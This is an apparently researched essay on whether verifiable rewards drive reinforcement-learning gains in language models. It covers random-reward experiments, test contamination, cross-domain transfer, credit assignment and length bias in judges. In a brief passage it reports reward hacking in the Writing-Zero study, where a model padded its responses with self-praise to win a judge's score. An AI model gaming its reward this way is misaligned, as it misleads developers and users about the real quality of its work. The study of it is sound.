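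Results from the research organisation METR seem to support the opposite conclusion. METR is best known for measuring models' time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on how well models can help with AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

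Newsroom America connects this contrast with training. It says that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check solutions, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. That may well be true, but the contrast cannot confirm it, because designing an evaluation differs from fixing a program in much more than ease of checking. For example, models may have far fewer worked examples of evaluation design to learn from. Counting useful designs can also hide progress, as any pass-or-fail measure can, because the count stays at zero while the designs improve from hopeless to nearly useful.

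The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic describes how fast abilities improve, while the contrast between judgment and coding is about how good models are at a given time. Two abilities can improve at the same rate while one stays well behind the other.

Even agreement about the trends would not settle what verifiability does. Suppose that training with a checker adds 12 points in mathematics and training with a judge adds 12 in writing, so that the curves match. If a judge would have added only 6 points in mathematics, then the checker doubles the gain there, but the comparison hides this because the judge adds more in writing than in mathematics. People who cite matching curves to show that verifiability is unimportant make the same mistake as people who cite slower progress on tasks that require judgment to show that it is decisive, because both attribute a difference between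 kinds of task, or the lack of one, to the checker.

Establishing that two curves match is also hard. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, a figure Anthropic cites as part of its trend. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but the measure would still favour self-contained work that is easy to verify. METR acknowledged a similar limit in a separate study of Anthropic, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but warned that the index behind the estimate measures easy-to-verify tasks and might exaggerate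 the real improvement.

### Checks that help outside training

Comparing tasks within one subject removes some of these difficulties. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports very high performance on software engineering (SWE) tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources. Its main explanation is that, after training, a model can write its own tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. A model that had learned entirely from a judge's rewards could, in principle, do the same.

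Toner describes a simpler way to use a check after training: let a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a test of difficult puzzles, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, though OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them. So verifiability can explain the gap even if the training reward makes no difference. In the equation, this kind of help is part of the domain effect, because a task remains easy to check when the developer replaces the training checker with a judge.

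Redwood Research also estimates that models' time horizons on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work are roughly a half to a third of those on METR's benchmark tasks. It says the gap does not seem to be growing rapidly. Ordinary work is probably harder to check than a benchmark task, but it also tends to need more background knowledge and contact with colleagues.

Slow progress in computer use suggests that a verifiable reward is not enough for fast improvement. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh observes that models have improved more slowly at using computers than at mathematics and coding, although it is easy to check whether, for instance, a model's order from a website went through. He mentions a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the large amount of context that video takes up, but puts more weight on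 the difficulty of practising. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model each try to add a feature to the same software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies practising on its checkout page. Building realistic imitations of websites instead takes a lot of labour.

This counts against the claim that verifiability is sufficient, but it is another comparison between domains, so it cannot show that practice is the missing factor. Dwarkesh predicts that computer use will improve a great deal once AI can build good imitations of websites cheaply, which would help test the idea. The result would be more informative if the pretraining data and the check stayed the same while the supply of practice environments grew.

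For tasks that are hard to verify, developers may have to rely on skills that models learned from other tasks. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau separates the question of how well reinforcement learning carries over to other tasks in general from whether there is an extra barrier between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks. In his example, which stays within mathematics, a model trains on olympiad problems, and the researcher then tests how well it compares the clarity of two proofs. Pfau guesses that such indirect training would need 3 to 10 times as many samples as direct training to reach the same performance.

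Even if experiments confirmed that guess, the number would not establish a barrier, because training on one task seldom prepares a model perfectly for another. A model might also need several times as many algebra samples as geometry samples to improve equally at geometry, although a program can check both. To show a barrier, experiments would have to find a larger multiplier for the hard-to-verify task than for an easy-to-verify task that differs just as much from the training problems.

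## What the model already learned in pretraining

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without teaching it much. A model may already be able to solve a problem but often fail because it uses a poor method or puts the answer in the wrong place. A little training of almost any kind may fix that. If that training used a checker, researchers would credit the checker for skill that came from pretraining. The same checker might raise the score far less in a subject that pretraining had barely covered.

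A researcher can test for this by keeping the model, problems and algorithm the same and replacing the checker with a reward that contains no information about which answers are right. Like a placebo in a drug trial, this shows how much the model improves without feedback on correctness.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model with about seven billion parameters from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO using five rewards, each either 0 or 1, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

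| Reward | A response earns the point if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the answer box | 13.8 |

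Subtracting the random run's gain from the checker's 29.1 points suggests that knowing which answers were right accounts for only 7.7 of them. This estimate is rough, because the two runs may improve the model in different ways, but without the random run a reader would probably credit the checker with all 29.1 points. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that other studies include runs like these as controls. A comparison of mathematics with writing would need such a control for each subject, because a judge's rewards for stories may also bring out skill that the model already had.

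The result depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues trained eight more general-purpose models in the same way, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. Random and wrong-answer rewards nearly always failed to help the Llama and OLMo2 models, and some of these models got worse. Both OLMo2 models improved substantially only when the rewards were based on true answers. The subject was mathematics in every case, but a researcher who used only OLMo2 would have concluded that the checker was essential, and one who used only Qwen2.5-Math would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

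It is surprising that assigning rewards by coin toss helps any model. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and the two effects should cancel on average. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the improvement.

### A habit of writing code

One explanation for the gains from random rewards is that training strengthened a useful habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 and predicted the code's output, although it had no way to run it. It was right in 60.9% of these answers and in 28.0% of the rest. After training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

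Two further experiments support this. Shao and colleagues started every answer from the untrained model with a sentence saying it would use Python, which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for including the word "python", and accuracy rose in the Qwen2.5-Math models but hardly in the others.

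Code can't be the whole explanation, however. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. When correct answers were rewarded, the use of code first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that the model learned something from these rewards that it had not learned from random ones.

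A habit from pretraining can also lower accuracy. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those answers were right, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Averaged over the rewards that changed its habits, nearly all of its improvement came from questions on which it stopped writing code.

Shao and colleagues attribute the ability of random rewards to strengthen a habit to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% above or below its old value. Within these limits, random pushes up and down cancel. Above the upper limit, clipping blocks further pushes up but not pushes down, so the probability tends to fall back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability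 can reach, so clipping never blocks its increases. A token that starts at 0.5 reaches its limit at 0.6. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely may become more likely still, whatever the rewards are.

The evidence that clipping explains the gains from random rewards is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy, though some runs still improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the same model in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the rest of the update signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. However, this calculation compares sizes within an update, and a small but consistent effect can accumulate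 over many updates while larger random ones cancel out. Their runs are better evidence against clipping, but the results varied a lot. Shao and colleagues kept clipping as their explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

### Memorised test questions

The Qwen models' pretraining data may also have included the test problems. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models only the beginning of each problem. One problem, cut off after 40% of its length, read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The full problem asks how many such $n$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama3.1-8B generated a different question.

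They ran the same test on all of MATH-500 and on a newer benchmark, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5. The table shows the results when the models were given the first 60% of each problem.

| Model | MATH-500: rest reproduced exactly | MATH-500: correct answer | LiveMathBench: rest reproduced exactly | LiveMathBench: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
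| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen's MATH-500 figures are hard to explain unless the problems, and probably their solutions, were in its pretraining data. Researchers call this contamination. Skill alone would not let a model predict the missing words, and if the endings were easy to predict, Llama would have completed more of them correctly.

Results on newer problems suggest that memory caused the gains from random rewards, though contamination alone doesn't prove it. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and true answers added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which came after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that true answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

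To rule out contamination, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, such as long chains of fractions and squares, that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these at a time and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than mathematical strength, because a strong model should have improved on the clean problems under those rewards too.

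The second half of this conclusion is less well supported than the first. Novelty is not the only difference between long decimal calculations and competition problems. The Qwen2.5 models got worse at the calculations as the number of steps grew, so a model that is strong at competition mathematics may be weak at this task. The rewards also differed in form. Exact matches with long decimals were so rare that the researchers let the correct reward vary between 0 and 1 according to how close the answer was, while the random reward was still a coin toss between 0 and 1. The experiment shows that accurate feedback helped on unfamiliar problems, but not that memory was the only source of the gains on familiar ones.

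Another part of the gain may be unrelated to mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, the Qwen models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, the standard markers that set off each speaker's turn in a conversation. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about the accuracy that reinforcement learning later reached, so much of the apparent improvement was adjustment to the format. Such a low starting score can make any reward look effective. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the same model's performance by 19.4% without any training.

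*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. In its tests, the paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But adjusting to a prompt format or switching to code would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so this definition partly assumes the conclusion.

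### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues argue that whether random rewards help depends on how good the model already is at the training problems. They trained a version of Llama 3 that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and was much better at mathematics than the ordinary version. With random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, didn't show similar gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models improved early in training.

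These results count against the ideas that only Qwen benefits and that contamination is a sufficient cause. Contamination may still contribute, because Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama and the model it learned from show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. A perfect checker would give the correct responses rewards above the group average, and these leads would add up to a certain total. Coin tosses sometimes reward wrong responses and miss correct ones, and the expected loss from this total is

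$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues infer that stronger models suffer less damage and so are more likely to improve. But the total under a perfect checker is also $n(G-n)/G$, so assigning rewards by coin toss removes all of it on average, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less because it had less to gain from the checker on those problems. This helps explain why stronger models' accuracy fluctuates less during training, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises.

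### Identical responses, different models

A stronger model also writes better responses, so its training data differ from a weaker model's. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design to separate the effect of the model's strength from that of the data. They took two of the many checkpoints (copies saved during training) that OLMo-2's developers have released. One came from the end of the main pretraining phase, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other had gone through 5 billion more tokens of mid-training, a later phase that uses selected, higher-quality and task-focused text.

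Each checkpoint generated responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the responses. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, 16 times each, so that both received the same responses and rewards.

| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
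| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from either set of responses. Better responses helped both checkpoints, but response quality cannot explain the gap between them because it was the same for both. Leaked test questions are also an unlikely cause, since the problems were synthetic. Something about the later checkpoint made it improve more readily.

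The 80.0% is less impressive than it looks. An average gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs is 72 points in total, and that one run accounts for 66.5 of them, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The last row is stronger evidence because its average doesn't depend on a single run.

Mao and colleagues also trained checkpoints from many stages in the ordinary way, on each model's own responses. After only 34 billion tokens of pretraining, rewards based on true answers raised scores on the arithmetic problems by an average of 0.4 points. At the end of pretraining, they raised scores by 79.5 points, while random rewards raised them by 4.3. After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, with the gain coming from four of the eight runs. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged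 from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. An effect this unstable could be compatible with the flat results that Shao and colleagues got from OLMo2.

The jump from 0.4 to 79.5 points matters more for the debate about verifiability than the random rewards do. The kind of problem, the use of true rewards and the model's design all stayed the same, but the model had learned more beforehand. Results can also differ between tasks at the same point in pretraining. After 462 billion tokens, training with true answers brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on questions that require looking up and combining invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. Verifiability doesn't explain this difference, because a program can check both kinds of answer.

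A model's familiarity with a subject depends on more than how much text about it the model has read. OLMo-2's response to random rewards changed sharply after mid-training on 5 billion tokens, which added only about 0.1% to what it had already seen. The kind of text probably matters, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the new material caused the change. Pretraining data also contain a great deal of fiction, but that may not prepare a model to improve at fiction the way worked solutions prepare it to improve at mathematics.

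In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve. One mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics to learn, so it must have triggered behaviour that the model had acquired earlier.

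### Six domains with checkable answers

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared a wider range of domains, using a checkable reward of 0 or 1 in each. Their data set, Guru, covers six domains. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B and of Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 examples from each domain, then tested every copy on all six.

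| Domain | Typical task | Check | Benefit from training on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | Rules that match the final answer | Clear |
| Code | Programming problems | Test cases | Clear |
| Science | Questions collected from the web | A small language model with a reference answer | Clear |
| Logic | Puzzles with a single solution | Rules that match the final answer | Little |
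| Simulation | Predicting a program's output or input without running it | Rules that match the final answer | Little |
| Tabular | Questions about data in tables | Rules that match the final answer | Little |

Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on other domains. To improve at logic, simulation and tabular tasks, they mostly needed training examples from the same domain. Differences in verifiability explain this pattern poorly. Science had the least exact check but still improved with training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tabular tasks used the same kind of check as mathematics.

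Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had seen much more mathematics, code and science in pretraining than material from the other three domains. They think training on almost any task could therefore bring out the model's skills in those subjects, whereas it had to learn something new in the other three. This fits the random-reward results, but it is a hypothesis, because they did not measure how much of each kind of material the model had seen. Simulation is harder to explain this way, because its prompts are Python programs, which are common in pretraining data. Perhaps the model had seen plenty of code but few exercises in tracing what code does.

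Repeated sampling gives the hypothesis some further support. If training only makes existing skills easier to use, the original model should catch up when it gets many attempts at each problem. On AIME problems, the original Qwen2.5-7B caught up with the version trained on all of Guru at 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives where from a list of clues, the trained model still solved more than the original when both got many attempts. But the result depended on model size as well as subject, because the original 32-billion-parameter model never caught up on AIME.

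Task difficulty could also explain why some tasks gain more than others from training on other domains. In mathematics, such training helped much more on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME, and in code it helped more on simple exercises than on competition problems. The tasks with the lowest starting scores, including some in logic and simulation, gained almost nothing from it. Hard tasks may need their own training data even when the model already knows their subject well.

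The choice of training problems within a domain also affects what carries over to other domains. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored 5.9 points higher on the 2024 AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises. Both runs used the same subject and type of check, so the result of a comparison between domains can depend on how difficult each domain's problems are.

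## Output length and the part that is graded

Mathematics and writing also differ in how much text a model produces for each reward and how much of that text affects the reward. Output length is the number of tokens in a response. Episode length is the number of actions or turns the model takes before the reward arrives. The graded part is the portion of the work that can change the reward, such as a boxed answer or a whole story. Moving from mathematics to writing usually changes both output length and the graded part, and moving to an agent that uses tools changes all three.

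Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives typical lengths for several kinds of training:

| Task and reward | Tokens per episode | Episode length | Graded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problem, answer checker | About 500 | One response | Final answer |
| Hard competition problem, answer checker | 10,000 to 30,000 or more | One response | Final answer |
| Chat reply, reward model | About 500 | One response | Whole reply |
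| Software repair, hidden tests | About 131,000 in one set-up | About 64 turns | Finished program |

DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. The checker grades only that number, which is a tiny part of the response. In chat, where replies are much shorter, a reward model scores the entire reply.

### One score for many tokens

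GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response. Working out how much each token contributed to the reward is called credit assignment. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that giving every token the same return makes the estimated update noisy, because it also changes the probabilities of tokens that didn't affect the reward.

A simplified calculation shows how length matters. Suppose that one token decides the outcome and that each of the $L$ tokens adds independent noise of the same size. The noise then grows with $\sqrt{L}$ while the useful signal stays the same:

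$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

A 23,000-token response is 46 times as long as a 500-token one, so its update is about 6.8 times as noisy, and an equally reliable update requires 46 times as many responses. Real solutions usually contain more than one decisive token, so the true effect of length is probably smaller.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how often a single score for a whole response rewards wrong steps or penalizes right ones. It split 1,000 mathematics solutions by a small model into steps and had each step judged separately. In responses with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would earn the same reward as the others. In responses with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right but would get the same penalty as the others. Good steps should still appear more often in successful responses, so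 training can eventually distinguish them from bad ones, but it needs more attempts.

Long episodes also make it harder to assign credit. Zhang points out that if an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and then acts correctly dozens of times, a single final score penalises all of these actions equally. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) splits the problem into deciding how much credit each action deserves and dividing that credit among the action's tokens. More turns make the first task harder, and longer turns make the second harder. Tests can check a repaired program equally well after 2 turns or 64, so slow learning on long tasks does not necessarily mean that the check is poor.

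If credit assignment were the only factor, a model would learn more slowly from 23,000-token mathematics solutions than from 500-token chat replies. Credit assignment therefore can't explain why a model improves more at mathematics than at chat, though it might explain a larger improvement at mathematics than at writing very long stories.

### Why outputs grow or shrink

The score from a final-answer check does not depend on length unless the developer sets a limit or a penalty. A correct answer scores one point whether the response is 200 tokens long or 2,000, but a response that reaches the token limit before giving its answer scores zero.

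A judge's score depends on the whole text, and length can affect it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this bias in reward models to their training data, where the preferred responses tend to be longer, so the models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studies language-model judges of medical answers. It found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking on one set of questions and 3.00 places in six-turn conversations. These are correlations, and longer answers may also have been more complete.

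Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, varied the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers by changing its instructions. They compared the results with the model's ordinary answers, which have a win rate of 50% against themselves by definition. Asking the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. However, the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their length.

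The training algorithm can also affect response length when the reward does not depend on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001 in a 1,000-token response but only −0.00025 in a 4,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less, per token, than short ones, and among right responses it favours the short ones. They found the same division in several popular PPO implementations. Removing it from GRPO stopped wrong responses from growing ever longer.

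*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the opposite tendency in GSPO, a related algorithm. Most of the responses that GSPO's clipping rule leaves in the update are correct, so outputs get shorter. If a study uses different algorithms for its RLVR and RLHF runs, the outputs may differ in length for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Output length can change in different directions even when the algorithm is the same and all rewards are verifiable. In the single-domain runs by Cheng and colleagues, outputs grew in mathematics and science, shrank in code, logic and tabular tasks, and stayed about the same length in simulation. The type of check doesn't explain this, because it was the same for mathematics and logic. The training mixture also affected length. Logic outputs shrank throughout training on logic alone, but first grew and then shrank when a model trained on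 all six domains together.

Length can vary just as much between two rewards that are both unverifiable. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained the same base model on writing tasks in two ways. One run used an ordinary reward model that gives each response a single score. The other used a language model that compares two responses, writes a critique and scores both. (The paper calls the second reward verifiable, but it involves no reference answer.) The paper gives these lengths without a unit:

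| Reward | Mean response length | Of which self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1,292 | 58 |

Self-explanation here means text that justifies or praises the response, such as a note on how well a story meets the request. It accounts for 359 of the 580 extra units in the first model's responses. The rewards may not be the only cause of this difference, because the first run used GRPO and the second used a new algorithm. The first model scored higher than the second on the public WritingBench (8.87 against 8.29) but lower on the researchers' own test (2.83 against 3.84). The researchers saw some of the first model's responses turn into gibberish during training, and they attribute its WritingBench score to reward hacking.

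Developers who expect this problem may correct for length on only one kind of task. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and science questions with a checker and on general requests with a reward model, and they added a length penalty only to the general requests. One part of the penalty applies to answers much longer than the thinking before them, and the other applies to long answers regardless of the length of the thinking.

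For example, a 2,000-token answer after 500 tokens of thinking loses about 2.3 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The same answer after 1,600 tokens of thinking loses 1 point, so the penalty can favour a longer response overall. When Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty, answers to general requests grew rapidly while the thinking stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew, but the answers stayed shorter than without it. The two kinds of task therefore differed in how length was treated, as well as in subject and reward.

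### Grading an answer or the whole solution

Researchers can study the effect of the graded part by keeping the problems the same and changing what earns the reward. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did this with school word problems and a half-billion-parameter model. In one run, a program checked only the final answer. In another, it compared each calculation with a reference solution and rewarded the proportion that were right. Both rewards were verifiable, but accuracy on final answers reached 53.75% with the answer reward and 63.73% with the step reward.

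The step reward also made solutions wordier, despite a penalty for using too many steps. On a sample of 45 questions, the number of steps differed from the reference solution by 6.49 on average, compared with 3.64 for the answer reward. Only 22% of solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the answer reward. A reward based 90% on the answer and 10% on the steps didn't help, giving only 49.3% accuracy. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but chance differences between runs could also explain the low accuracy.

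Mang and colleagues compared a final-answer reward with a reward from a language model that graded whole solutions against a rubric. They gave each trained model 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME. At least one attempt had both a right answer and sound reasoning on 26.7% of the problems with the answer reward and 62.6% with the rubric. When only the answer had to be right, the figures were 57.9% and 83.9%. The miracle steps described earlier fell by 71%.

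The rubric reward was less verifiable than the answer check, yet it led to better mathematics. The two runs differed in both the grader and the part of the output that was graded. A third run, in which the language model graded only final answers, would help separate the effects of these two changes.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead reduces the graded part to a single letter. It shows the model two existing responses to an open-ended request and asks it to put the letter of the better one in a box, which a program can check against a recorded preference. The subject stays the same, but the task family changes because the model now practises judging rather than writing.

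### Controlling for length

The simplest control is to set the same token limit for every run, as Yin and colleagues did at 3,072 tokens. However, that limit would not affect a 500-token chat reply but would cut off a 23,000-token solution long before its answer. Reporting how often responses reach the limit would show whether this happened.

The same length penalty can also affect graded and pass/fail rewards differently. If a reward model gives a long response 0.52 and a short one 0.50, a brevity bonus of 0.05 reverses their order. If a checker gives them 1 and 0, the same bonus leaves the long, correct one well ahead. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, tested this by applying one length adjustment to the same stored groups of responses. The adjustment reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages with graded scores, but only 0.30%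 when the researchers converted those scores to pass or fail. They did not repeat the comparison in RLVR training.

To fix this, they calculate advantages from quality alone and then give a bonus only to shorter responses whose advantage is already positive. On one model, this made outputs 32% shorter than training without length control did, and kept the full average gain in quality. Two other methods kept about 75% of the gain at similar lengths. *SERL* (2025), in which a model learns from judging its own responses, instead counts a comparison only when the two responses are similar in length.

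Researchers can also adjust for length after training. Dubois and colleagues fit a statistical model to a judge's choices between an evaluated model $m$ and a baseline $b$:

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\operatorname{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The $\tanh$ function makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting $\Delta$ to zero estimates how often $m$ would win if both responses were equally long. With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers. The correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, rose from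 0.94 to 0.98.

Controlling length may not remove the underlying problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, so suppressing one can shift training towards another.

### When length is a result of the reward

A reward can cause a model to write more, so adjusting for length may remove part of the reward's effect. In an invented example, a model trained with a reward model scores 12 points higher on a chat test than one trained with a checker, and the lead falls to 7 points after the adjustment. The 12 points are the reward's total effect, of which an estimated 7 are direct and 5 come from longer answers. The total effect is more useful to a developer whose users want fuller answers, and the direct effect to a researcher who suspects that the judge overrates long answers.

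*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives the objection some support. It finds that length affects judges mainly through the amount of information in a response. If users need that information, adjusting for length hides a real improvement. The self-praise in *Writing-Zero* is a better reason to adjust, since it adds length without improving the writing.

Adjustment can also bias the estimate of the direct effect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, imagine a trial of a civics class meant to increase voting. Researchers compare only students who have little interest in politics afterwards. The students in this group who took the class stayed uninterested despite it, and they may have been unlikely to vote anyway. The class can then appear to reduce voting even if it increased it. Such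 bias can go in either direction and be any size.

The same thing could happen if researchers compared only responses of about 300 words. A model trained with a checker might write that much only for demanding requests, while a model trained with a reward model might do so only for simple ones. Comparing responses to the same request, as AlpacaEval does, reduces this problem, but responses of equal length may still differ in other ways that affect their scores.

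One safeguard is to report results with and without adjusting for length, and to add a measure that length can hardly affect. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) does this after removing an internal signal linked to empathy from a language model, which also affected response length. A judge's scores for one kind of empathy fell, but most of the fall disappeared after adjusting for length. A separate classifier, which used only the first 64 tokens of its input, showed a fall of 0.199 before the adjustment and 0.193 after it. The paper therefore bases its conclusion on the classifier and treats the judge's larger fall as partly an effect of length.

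A token limit set before training avoids the bias that Montgomery and colleagues describe, because the reward cannot affect the limit. Training with each reward under both a tight and a loose limit would show whether one reward's advantage depends on how much the model can write.

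## Changing prompts and rewards separately

Yin and colleagues trained the same model many times with one recipe, changing the prompts in some runs and the reward in others. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, which is pretrained and has four billion parameters. Every run used PPO and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts.

The prompts came from three pools, called math, web and chat. The math prompts were competition problems, and the web prompts were questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering. Both had reference answers. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and had no reference answers. The checker, a fixed rule for the math prompts and a small language model for the web prompts, looked only at the final answer. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored whole responses.

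| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Math | Checker | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Math | Reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Web | Checker | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| Web | Reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Chat | Checker | Not run | Not run | Not run |
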